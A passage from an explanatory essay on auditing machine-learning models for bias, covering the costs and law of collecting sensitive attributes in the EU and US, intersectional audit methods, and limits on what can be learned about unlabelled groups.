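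People also worry about what the company will do with their answers. One social media team wanted demographic data to make its search results more diverse, but the users it surveyed refused. One concern was "what are you not showing me?" Staff at another company felt they couldn't ask about race because the public already distrusted how the company handled data. Inferring the attribute doesn't necessarily avoid the objection. One interviewee's organisation would not infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent.

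Companies can reduce the risk by limiting who sees the labels. Interviewees at American financial institutions said a separate compliance team held the race labels, tested each finished model and sent it back if it was discriminatory. Because the engineers never see the labels or the details of the test, it is harder for them to tune a model to pass, but they also may not know what to fix.

Publishing results can leak information too. If a company reports that its model rejected 100% of the disabled Black women who applied, and only one applied, her colleagues may be able to work out that she was rejected. The auditor can withhold figures for very small groups, but those are often the intersectional subgroups that a finer audit was meant to examine.

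Several interviewees also worried that labels would become evidence against the company. A lender that got more people to provide labels could therefore increase its own liability. Lawyers weighed the benefit of testing for bias against the chance that the data would leak or that an opponent would obtain it in a lawsuit. They were most reluctant when the company had no plan for fixing what it might find.

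A lawsuit over a real disparity may help the people in the data, whereas a privacy breach harms them. The risk of liability explains why companies avoid labels, but it is a poor argument for avoiding them. Not having labels can also protect companies from enforcement. One interviewee in finance said that, in practice, regulators did not enforce the rules against discrimination by sexuality, because they knew the data was hard to obtain.

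### European law

Under *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Britain has kept the article with small changes. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can compare men with women under the ordinary data-protection rules, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups or to find out how a model treats people with a disability.

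Explicit consent is one such exception. It works well for volunteers in a test set, but less well for a company's entire customer base, because the audit has to leave out everyone who refuses.

The EU's AI Act provides another. Its original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk AI systems process these special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting CVs and scoring credit among the high-risk uses. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. A bank that bought a scoring model was a deployer and could not rely on Article 10(5), even though it had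 the customers and their repayment records.

This changed on 27 July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and replaced Article 10(5) with a broader exception, Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep their permission. It now also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, if the possible bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The regulation gives the example of tools that score people's applications for public permits or licences.

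The safeguards remain the same. An organisation that relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions on top of the usual data-protection rules:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
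4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The first condition means that a company must consider methods that don't use sensitive labels before it collects any. A search for high-error slices might be enough to find a fault in the model. But if the company suspects that the model fails one ethnic group, it has a good argument for collecting labels, because the search can't measure that group's error rate without them.

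The fifth condition makes it harder for an auditor to rerun the same test on next year's model, which is one of the main advantages of labels. A company that has to delete its labels after correcting the bias will need to collect them again or keep a separate set of labels from volunteers who have consented to longer use.

In January 2026 the EU's two data-protection bodies recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary".

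Article 4a permits the use of sensitive labels but does not oblige most organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have that duty under another part of the Act, but the same amendment postponed it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Until then, providers may use sensitive labels to prepare for the duty.

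The EU is also considering adding an exception to the GDPR for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, from ztfr.eu, distinguishes this from the deliberate use of such data under Article 4a. In March 2026, EU leaders called for agreement on all pending packages of this kind by the end of the year, according to the Council of the European Union.

### American law

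Whether American lenders may ask about protected attributes depends on the type of loan. For a credit card or car loan, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. For a loan to buy or refinance the applicant's main home, lenders must ask about race, ethnicity, sex, age and marital status, though the applicant may decline to answer. Another rule requires some small-business lenders to collect the owners' race, ethnicity and sex, but KPMG (2026) reported that the CFPB narrowed it in 2026.

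Since the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) rule, lenders may ask the otherwise banned questions as part of a self-test of their compliance with equal credit law. The lender must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. An attribute-based audit of car loans is therefore legal, but its labels come from volunteers and have the response problems described above.

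The federal incentive to run such an audit has weakened. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule removing disparate impact from its equal credit regulation, effective 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Disparate impact is the principle that a neutral-looking policy can be illegal if it harms one group disproportionately without good reason. This is the kind of discrimination that comparing approval or error rates reveals best.

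The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued on 29 October to challenge the change. The new rule kept the ban on asking about protected attributes, so lenders still bear the cost of getting labels but have one fewer legal reason to get them.

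New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated screening tool without an annual audit covering sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined. Lenders in the city, by contrast, may not ask a credit-card applicant's race outside a self-test. Hiring companies are also better placed to comply. Several interviewees in that industry could already get the gender and race categories that American employers use for federal reporting.

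The city's 2023 rules and guidance do not let an auditor fill in missing labels with inferred race or sex. The auditor may, however, leave a category out of the required ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer can therefore comply without comparing the selection rate of a group that makes up 1% of the data with any other group's, no matter how many labels the employer has.

### Making labels cheaper

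Defenders of attribute-based audits reply that many of these costs come from making every company collect its own labels, and that companies can share a test set instead. The British police photographs have now been used to test three companies' software, which spreads the cost of recruiting and labelling over all three.

Voluntary surveys can also work better than they have in finance. A healthcare manager compared collecting demographic data to asking for blood donations, and Andrus and colleagues suggest that other industries might get more answers by presenting their requests this way. Healthcare has an advantage, though, because patients can see why a doctor might need the information. Outside pressure also helps. Interviewees said some companies began limited collection after the public paid attention to bias in their services.

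A trusted third party can keep the labels away from the company. It collects attributes from people who consent, receives the company's decisions and outcome labels for the same people, links the two files, and returns only the error rate for each group. A bank could learn that its model has a higher error rate for Black women without knowing which of its customers are Black women. The privacy risk remains, but it moves to the third party, which now holds a very sensitive file.

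In Europe, the order of these steps matters. A company that holds labels under Article 4a may not pass them to another party, which rules out sending them to an independent auditor. The arrangement is easier to defend if the third party collects the labels itself, with explicit consent, and the company supplies only decisions and outcomes. (These may still be sensitive if, for example, the model predicts an illness.)

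National statistics offices often already hold labels for most of the population. They can link a company's or agency's records to their own and release only totals, as Statistics Netherlands did for an audit of Dutch student-grant checks. This avoids the need for a survey, which some people wouldn't answer. It works only if the state records the attribute and the office is willing to help.

Even with free and accurate labels, an audit can be imprecise for a small group because it has few members to measure. A lender with 5,000 customers has about 50 from a group that makes up 1% of the population. If its model is wrong for 20% of them, the estimated error rate for future members of that group has a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way.

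## What audits of one attribute at a time miss

An auditor who checks race and sex separately can overlook a badly served group, even with complete and accurate labels. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw found that American courts had considered race and sex separately in Black women's claims, an approach she called a single-axis framework.

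In 1976 a federal court decided a case that five Black women had brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. When it later cut jobs by seniority in a recession, every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The court let the women claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It saw no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race case against the company. (Some other courts have accepted that the law protects Black women as a group.)

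In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a court made the opposite mistake by confining the plaintiff to figures for Black women alone, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. Her other figures showed a large gap between men and women in supervisory jobs, and a smaller one between Black and white men. There were so few Black women that two promotions would have brought their share of supervisory jobs up to the expected level, and the court was not persuaded that the employer had discriminated.

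Crenshaw argues that Black women sometimes share the experience of white women or of Black men and sometimes have an experience of their own. By the same reasoning, an auditor needs figures for women and for Black people as well as for Black women. Estimates for the larger groups are more precise, but they can hide differences between the subgroups within them.

### Four groups whose errors cancel out

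Suppose a model makes decisions about 1,000 people in each of four groups, with these error rates:

| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| White | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Black and white | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The model is wrong five times as often about Black women as about white women. A single-attribute audit misses this gap because it compares only the totals, and the error rate is 15% for women, men, Black people and white people.

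If the groups are the same size, a rate of 15% for women means only that the rates for Black and white women add up to 30%. The rate for Black women could be anywhere from 0% to 30% without changing any of the four totals.

Exact cancellation is unlikely, because the model would have to do as badly on some other group as it does on Black women. Partial masking is more common. If the audit finds error rates of 15% for women and for Black people and 5% for men and for white people, it reveals two gaps of 10 points. But the rate for Black women must then be between 20% and 30%, so the audit understates how badly the model serves them. All three products in the Gender Shades audit showed this pattern, with higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women or darker-skinned people as a whole.

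The auditor in the four-group example had race and sex labels for all 4,000 people, so a lack of labels did not cause the miss. The auditor could have found the problem by calculating a rate for each of the four groups from the same file.

Removing the labels from the audit may not help either. Suppose the auditor leaves race and sex in the file as ordinary columns and uses a decision tree to search for errors. The tree splits people by one column at a time, choosing whichever column best separates errors from correct decisions. Splitting by race gives an error rate of 15% on both sides, and so does splitting by sex. Neither split improves the separation, so the tree may stop or choose an irrelevant column that looks slightly better by chance. Splitting by race and then by sex would reveal the whole pattern, but the search is greedy, meaning it chooses each split only for its immediate gain.

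An auditor who checks every pair of conditions will find the pattern, as would Slice Finder's lattice search. The effect size for Black women compared with everyone else would be 0.35, so the tool would report them at any threshold up to 0.35.

Audits of pairs of attributes can also miss a problem. Suppose the model also treats older and younger people differently, so that the error rate is 25% for people with an odd number of three characteristics (being Black, a woman or over 40) and 5% for everyone else. Every pair, such as Black women or women over 40, then has an error rate of 15%, and only a search of triples finds the problem. With 15 yes-or-no columns, there are 30 single conditions, 420 pairs, 3,640 triples and about 14 million combinations of all lengths.

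### Fairness gerrymandering

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a model approves Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, the model approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women.

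They propose auditing a large family of groups at once. A function g of a person's protected attributes x defines each group, with g(x) = 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. One function might return 1 for anyone who is Black, female and over 40. Another might add up points for several attributes and return 1 for anyone whose total is above a threshold. The audit is attribute-based because the auditor sees the protected attributes, the decisions and the outcomes, but none of the model's other inputs.

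The auditor can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. Any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group consisting of exactly the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the family to groups with a simple enough description, and weight each gap by the size of the group:

violation(g) = (g's share of the population) × |overall rate − rate within g|

A group's violation of demographic parity is its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its approval rate and the average. In one example, Black women make up a quarter of the population and have an approval rate 50 percentage points below average, so their violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For false positives, the auditor uses the false positive rate and counts only group members with Y = 0. A model passes if no group in the family has a violation above γ, a limit the auditor chooses.

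The weighting limits how much data an audit needs. With d yes-or-no attributes, the number of groups doubles with each added attribute, but the number of people needed to estimate all the weighted violations grows only in proportion to d. The difficulty is the computing time needed to find the worst group among so many.

### Auditing as a learning problem

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair group is equivalent to a standard machine learning problem, in which the auditor tries to predict the model's decision from people's protected attributes alone. If one of the rules the auditor considers predicts the decision better than guessing, it picks out people whom the model treats differently.

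In the example above, the model approves half the population, so guessing its decisions is right half the time. The rule "reject Black women and approve everyone else" matches the model's decision for 75% of people, 25 points better than guessing. The proof shows that when a rule beats guessing by some amount, either the people it selects or the people it leaves out have a violation of at least half that amount. Half of 0.25 is 0.125, which is the violation for Black women. To audit false positives, the auditor does the same using only people with Y = 0.

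Computer scientists call this weak agnostic learning. It is "weak" because the rule only has to beat guessing by some margin, and "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any rule in the family is perfect. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve this problem, or the auditing problem, for every data set in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of attributes. This is true even for simple families, such as groups defined by a list of conditions or by a points total.

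With three or four protected attributes, a computer can check every combination. The limit matters when there are dozens of attributes or when points totals define the groups. Even then, it applies to the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues point out that common learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in theory. They used linear regression to search the Communities and Crime data set for groups treated unfairly, defining the groups by points totals over 18 protected attributes.

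A shortcut like this can prove a model unfair, because anyone with enough data can check a large gap once the auditor has found the group. Finding no such group doesn't prove the model fair, since the method may have missed one. Like the decision tree, a linear regression on race and sex would find nothing in the four-group example, because neither attribute predicts errors by itself. The auditor could fix this by adding a column for race and sex combined, but would have to suspect the combination in advance.

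Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, asked whether auditing is easier when people's attributes follow bell curves. They defined each group as the people whose points total passes a threshold. If the threshold puts exactly half the population in each group, an efficient algorithm can find a gap within any chosen margin of the largest one, but the amount of data it needs rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

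For groups of other sizes, Hsu and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a group with even a small fraction of the worst violation, or reliably tell whether an unfair group exists. Their proof assumes that learning with errors, a problem from cryptography, is hard to solve.

Neither result fits a typical audit closely. Race and sex are categories, which do not follow bell curves, and a minority is less than half the population. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that lists of conditions are a more natural way to define groups for an audit, and suggest studying them in future work. But the negative result shows that auditing can be hard even when the data follow bell curves.

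### Comparing each subgroup with its counterpart

An auditor who suspects discrimination against one protected class can use Conditional Bias Scan, which Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2026) describe in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*. The method searches only within that class for the people whom a model treats worst, compared with similar people outside it. For instance, it compares Black women with women who are not Black. In the four-group example, this comparison shows a gap of 20 points, while a comparison of all Black people with all white people shows none.

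The 2023 preprint by Boxer and colleagues sets out four steps:

1. The auditor names the protected class and chooses a fairness measure. For false positives, the scan keeps only people with Y = 0 and looks at the model's decisions.
2. The scan estimates what the model would be expected to decide for each member of the class if membership made no difference. It learns this from people outside the class, giving more weight to those whose other features are typical of members.
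3. It searches for the subgroup of the class whose actual decisions depart most from the expected ones.
4. It repeats the search on data in which any link with the protected class is due to chance. This shows whether the worst subgroup is worse than a search through so many subgroups would produce anyway.

Each subgroup in step 3 is a set of allowed values for each of the other attributes, such as women who are under 25 or over 60. The scan starts from a random subgroup and improves it one attribute at a time, choosing the best set of values for that attribute while holding the others fixed. An attribute with ten values has 1,023 possible sets, but a mathematical shortcut lets the scan find the best one by checking only ten. The search can still get stuck on a subgroup that no change to a single attribute would improve, so the scan repeats it from several starting points.

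For yes-or-no decisions, the score for a subgroup S is

F(S) = the largest value, over q, of Σ [I × ln(q) − ln(qÎ − Î + 1)]

where the sum runs over everyone in S, I is 1 if the model made the decision in question and 0 otherwise, and Î is the expected probability of that decision. The number q is the factor by which the subgroup's odds differ from the expected odds. Suppose the scan expects the model to flag 20 of 100 Black women wrongly as high-risk, but it flags 35. The best q is 2.15 and the score is 6.1. With the same rates and 1,000 women, the score would be 61. The scan therefore tends to pick large subgroups over small ones with a similar gap, because it ranks subgroups by the strength of the evidence.

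In Boxer and colleagues' tests, the scan was substantially better at detecting bias than comparable methods, including the one by Kearns and colleagues. It also found statistically significant intersectional biases in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, and in a model trained on German credit data. The scan combines the two kinds of audit, because it needs labels for one protected class but searches freely among the other recorded attributes. An auditor who chooses race as the protected class and finds nothing should run the scan again for sex, because the comparison group will be different.

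### Thousands of groups, and the smallest of them

Crossing a handful of attributes produces a great many groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 for a European audit. They assume three yes-or-no attributes (such as whether someone is non-white), three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities:

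2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592

This leaves out age, which the law also protects. A lender with 5,000 customers would have fewer than two per group on average.

Himmelreich and colleagues object to weighting gaps by group size because it sets a lower standard for smaller groups. Under the formula that Kearns and colleagues use, a group one tenth the size of another can have a gap ten times as large and still pass. If the limit γ is 0.01, a model cannot fail the audit because of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, even if it is wrong about every member of that group and right about everyone else. Many people whom anti-discrimination law is meant to protect belong to such groups.

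The weighting can also discourage data collection, because a company that wants to pass has a reason to leave a group underrepresented. Suppose a model classifies 15% of a group correctly and 85% of everyone else. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its violation is about 0.007 and the model passes at a limit of 0.01. If the auditor recruits more members until they make up 10%, the violation rises to about 0.063 and the same model fails.

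Kearns and colleagues argue that some such allowance is unavoidable, since nobody can precisely estimate the rate for a tiny group. That imprecision justifies caution in an auditor's conclusions, but not a certificate of fairness. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by reporting the unweighted gap with its margin of error and saying that there are too few data to judge the smallest groups.

### Faring worst and being more than the sum

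Crenshaw wrote that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) treat this as a testable claim, where two attributes interact if their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. They argue that many audits of language models report such interactions without testing for them.

The usual test measures how far a model's treatment of each group is from its treatment of a reference, such as the average person. It flags people with two attributes if they are further from the reference than people with either attribute alone. Suppose a language model rates women 3 points higher for anxiety than the reference and Muslims 4 points higher for depression. If the effects simply add up, the model will rate Muslim women 3 points higher for anxiety and 4 points higher for depression. Their distance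 from the reference is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is more than the 3 for women or the 4 for Muslims, so the test flags them even though the two attributes don't interact.

The test can miss real interactions too. Suppose one attribute raises a model's anxiety rating by 4 points and another lowers it by 4, so the two effects sum to zero. If the model rates people with both attributes 2 points higher than people with neither, the attributes interact. The usual test misses this because 2 points is smaller than the 4-point effect of each attribute alone.

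Rahul and colleagues' alternative, Addis, uses a regression to estimate the separate effect of every attribute value. It adds these effects to predict each subgroup's average ratings, then measures how far the actual averages are from the prediction. To find out how large a gap chance would produce, it keeps each person's predicted ratings, randomly reverses the sign of the difference between their actual and predicted ratings, and repeats the calculation 2,000 times. This removes any interaction between attributes but keeps their separate effects. The usual test instead shuffles identities between people, which removes both, so it shows only whether identity matters at all.

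On 150 synthetic data sets in which attributes had separate effects but never interacted, the usual test flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per data set, and Addis flagged 0.09. Giving the usual measure the same sign-reversing check as Addis removed most of its false alarms. But when interactions were planted in the data, the usual measure with this check found only 32% of them, compared with 84% for Addis.

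The audit of real models used 10,000 invented Indian personas with different combinations of gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. Thirteen open language models rated each persona on 82 questionnaire items about traits such as extraversion and anxiety. Of the 738 subgroups defined by a pair of attribute values, the usual test flagged an average of about 52 per model (7.1%), and Addis flagged about 22 (3.0%). Only about nine were on both lists, so the usual test was a poor guide to interactions, and shortening its list would not have added the 13 or so subgroups that only Addis flagged.

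Gender identity combined with sexual orientation was the largest source of interactions in every model. Rahul and colleagues confirmed this by changing only those two labels in otherwise identical personas. Using the same technique, they found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The main test had missed it because too few personas shared each combination.

These results need some caution, partly because questionnaire answers are whole numbers and rounding can create small departures from the sum. On rounded synthetic data, Addis flagged at least one subgroup in 20% of data sets, against a target of 5%. Every published alternative that Rahul and colleagues tried did so in at least 73%. About half of the subgroups flagged in the real audit were not flagged again in a fresh sample. The study measures how models describe people, and Rahul and colleagues say that a flag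 does not show harm.

A subgroup can fare worst without any interaction, and can have a strong interaction without faring worst. These are error rates for two imaginary models:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Black women, if effects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 12% | 35% |

In Model 1, being a woman adds 5 percentage points to the error rate and being Black adds 10, so Black women have the highest error rate even though the two attributes don't interact. A test like Addis would correctly find no interaction. Yet the model is wrong about Black women four times as often as about white men, and a Black woman wrongly denied a loan is harmed just as much as if the attributes had interacted. In Model 2, the attributes interact strongly, but white women and Black men fare worse than Black women.

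Crenshaw describes both "double-discrimination", in which Black women suffer the combined effects of race and sex discrimination, and discrimination against them specifically as Black women. Model 1 resembles double-discrimination, which an auditor who reported only interactions would leave out.

Whether attributes interact also depends on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. In Model 1, the effects add up exactly in percentage points. As ratios, white women have twice the error rate of white men, and Black men have three times the rate of white men. Multiplying these ratios predicts six times the rate for Black women, or 30%, well above the actual 20%. The group with the highest error rate is the same on either scale.

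Interactions matter more when a developer tries to fix the model. In Model 1, removing the race gap and the sex gap separately would bring everyone to 5%. The four-group example has no race gap or sex gap to remove, so a developer has to reduce the errors for Black women and white men directly.

### Whether equal rates would be enough

Many computer scientists call a model intersectionally fair if its rates are equal across all combinations of protected attributes. The philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) argues in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that this definition misunderstands both intersectionality and fairness.

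Kong first objects that splitting people into finer categories diverts attention from racism and sexism, the focus of intersectionality. Face-analysis software may fail Black women because its training data contain few of them. That shortage results from the assumptions of the low-paid workers who collect the images, the instructions they are given, and companies employing few Black women as developers. A company could equalise its error rates without changing any of these conditions.

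This is a good reason not to treat a passed audit as proof that a company is fair. It is a weaker reason to avoid measuring the rates at all, because an audit can find a gap without explaining it, and Kong's own discussion of face analysis starts from the error rates in Gender Shades.

Equal selection rates can also preserve an existing inequality. Kong imagines a philosophy department, in a field with very few Black women, that receives applications from 30 white men and 3 Black women. If it admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, which leaves the field much as it was. Kong thinks that admitting two or all three of the Black women might be fairer. The example challenges demographic parity, but it is a weaker objection to comparing error rates, because a department that wanted to admit more Black women would still need to know whether its model's predictions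 about them were accurate.

Kong also sees a dilemma in choosing the groups. An auditor who crosses every attribute that might matter will soon have too few people to fill the groups, since 30 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion of them. Leaving some attributes out repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. Kong objects to using only legally protected attributes because the law took a long time to recognise sexual orientation and gender identity. Using only groups with enough data may exclude people who are missing from the data because of discrimination.

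Every auditor has to choose which attributes to include, though some choices are easier to defend than others. Auditing race and sex together still shows more than auditing each alone, and the auditor can publish the list of attributes so that others can object to it.

Objecting is harder when the system has no category for the people concerned. Kong cites the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary trans feminine person who has described going through American airport scanners. The operator has to select "male" or "female", and the scanner looks for departures from a typical body of that sex, so it raises an alarm for Costanza-Chock whichever button the operator presses. An auditor with the scanner's records could calculate false alarm rates for men and women, and break them down by race, but not for non-binary travellers. To do that, the auditor would first have to ask travellers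 about their gender.

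## What can be shown about a group whose members are not labelled

An auditor who has no protected-attribute labels can still prove a limit on how often a model is wrong about members of a group, using only the outcome labels and the group's share of the population. But the auditor can't determine the group's actual error rate from the same data, no matter how many records there are.

### The limit set by group size

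If a model is wrong about 10% of 1,000 people, it makes 100 errors. A group of 200 people can account for at most all 100 of them, so the model's error rate for that group can't exceed 50%. In general, for an overall error rate e and a group with share p of the population,

group's error rate ≤ min(1, e / p)

This follows because e equals p times the group's error rate plus (1 − p) times everyone else's, and the second term can't be negative.

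| Group's share | Limit if overall error is 10% | Limit if overall error is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |

The limit is useful for large groups and very accurate models. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, it doesn't rule out any error rate within the group unless the overall error rate is below 1%.

To check equalised odds, the auditor applies the limit separately to people who would repay and people who would default. For wrongful refusals, p is the group's share of the people who would repay, which is harder to find out than its share of the population.

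### Groups that the features can describe

A group reaches the 50% limit only if it contains every person the model got wrong, and few real groups do. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, get a lower figure by considering only groups that a chosen set of features, Z, can describe. The auditor finds the average error for each value of Z, then fills an imaginary group with people from the worst slices until it reaches a minimum share α of the population. The average error in that group is the worst-case figure, W(α). (Investors use the same calculation, called conditional value at risk, for the average loss in the worst α of cases.)

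Suppose a lender is wrong about 30% of applicants with a short credit history and 5% of the rest. If applicants with a short history make up 20% of the total, the overall error rate is 10%. If Z is the length of the credit history, the worst group with a 20% share consists of everyone with a short history, so W(0.2) is 30%, compared with the 50% that the size limit alone would allow. For a 10% share, the worst case is still 30%, while the size limit alone would allow 100%.

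An auditor can also calculate how large a group must be to guarantee that its error rate is acceptable. For a group whose share of applicants, α, is at least 20%, this lender's worst-case error rate is 0.05 + 0.05/α. If the highest acceptable error rate is 20%, every group that can be described by credit history and makes up at least a third of applicants passes. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness.

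With many features, hardly any two people share the same values, so the auditor can't average the errors for each value. Li and colleagues train a second model on part of the data to predict a person's error from Z. They use it on the rest of the data to find the worst group, then correct the result for the second model's mistakes. The result depends heavily on the choice of Z. If Z includes every input and the true outcome, it identifies exactly which decisions were wrong, and the worst case returns to the limit set by group size.

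One test of the method used models that predict the right dose of warfarin for 4,788 patients, with all the recorded features as Z. For groups of at least 5% of patients, the worst-case loss was up to six times the average, compared with the upper limit of 20 times that follows from group size alone.

In a second test, the method helped choose between models that classify land use from satellite images. Four models were about 60% accurate on images from before 2014, but one, based on a network called CLIP, had a much better worst case. On images taken from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was 38% accurate for Africa, the hardest region, compared with 31% to 33% for the other three models. Choosing by average loss on the older images would have led to one of those three instead.

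The worst-case figure assumes that the model makes errors on a group's members as often as on other people with the same Z, so it does not cover every group of the chosen size. If the lender's model is wrong more often about disabled applicants than about others with the same credit history, the error rate for disabled applicants can exceed 30%.

### Training for a group nobody has identified

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the same idea to train models. If a group makes up 20% of the population, no type of person can be more than five times as common in the group as in the population. This limits how much the group can differ from the population. Hashimoto and colleagues measure the difference by chi-square divergence and prove that a group with share α is within (1/α − 1)² of the population, provided the group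 is no more than half the population. They train the model to do as well as possible on whichever population within that distance it does worst on. In practice, the training ignores people whose loss is below a cutoff and penalises the rest by the square of the excess.

The researchers tested the method on software that suggests the next word as people type. They trained the software on tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, and had crowd workers use it to copy tweets in one of the dialects. In a simulation based on the workers' answers, the method raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the software from 70% to 85%. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly. The training did not use dialect labels, but the researchers needed them (estimated,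 in this case) to measure the benefit.

Hashimoto and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions. When the loss just counts errors, the worst possible group consists entirely of people the model misclassifies and may have little in common with any protected group. Wrong or malicious records also have high losses, so the method can treat them as a minority and fit the model to them.

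Protecting very small groups can make a model useless. *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (Martinez, Bertran and colleagues, 2021) proves that for two common measures of loss there is a critical group size, below which the best protection is to give every outcome the same probability for everyone. With two outcomes, the critical size is twice the average probability of the less likely one. For example, if every applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting, the critical size is 20% of applicants. A group of that size could consist of all the defaulters and an equal number of repayers. The features don't show which members will default, so a model that has to protect this group can do no better than predict a 50% risk for everybody.

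Results on medical data have also been disappointing. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several methods of improving results for the worst-served patients, and none consistently did better than ordinary training.

### Two populations with the same data

The following example shows why no search can recover the group's actual error rate. The file contains the features, outcomes and predictions for 1,000 people, and the model is wrong about 100 of them. A fifth of the people have a disability that nobody has recorded. The file fits both of these populations equally well:

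| | Disability unrelated to errors | Disability follows errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 200 disabled people | 20 | 100 |
| Errors among 800 others | 80 | 0 |
| Error rate for disabled people | 10% | 50% |
| Error rate for others | 10% | 0% |

Because the file is the same in both cases, an audit of it gives the same result. If that result is a single figure for the gap, it must be wrong for at least one of the populations. This is true of any search method, and a larger sample does not help, because the example works just as well with a million people. The file shows only that the error rate for disabled people is somewhere between 12.5 percentage points lower and 50 points higher than the rate for others.

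The second population is contrived, since no real group is likely to match a model's errors exactly. But smaller gaps are also impossible to detect from the file. If 40 of the errors affect disabled people, their error rate is 20% and everyone else's is 7.5%, and the file is still the same. An auditor may have good reasons to think one of these cases more likely, but those reasons have to come from outside the file.

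Kallus and colleagues proved that proxies usually narrow the range of possible values but don't reduce it to a single value. With two groups and two possible decisions, people with the same proxy value fall into four categories. The share in each category is unknown, and the data provide only three independent constraints on the four shares.

### Two ways a gap can arise

A slice search can find some group gaps and not others, depending on how they arise. One group may have more members in slices where the model does badly for everyone. Or the model may do worse for one group than for another within the same slice. The total gap between groups A and B is the sum of the two parts:

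gap = Σ (a − b) × e_B + Σ a × (e_A − e_B)

Each sum runs over the slices. For each slice, a and b are the shares of groups A and B that fall in it, and e_A and e_B are their error rates there. The first sum is the composition part and the second is the within-slice part. According to *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025), researchers have long used this kind of split to study wage gaps between men and women. Evelyn Kitagawa introduced similar principles in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published their versions in 1973.

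Two imaginary banks have the same gap for opposite reasons. Each has equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. At Oak Bank, 60% of group A and 20% of group B have a short credit history. At Elm Bank, short credit histories are equally common in both groups.

| | Error rate, short history | Error rate, long history | Group A overall | Group B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Bank | 30% for both groups | 5% for both groups | 20% | 10% |
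| Elm Bank | 20% for A, 10% for B | 20% for A, 10% for B | 20% | 10% |

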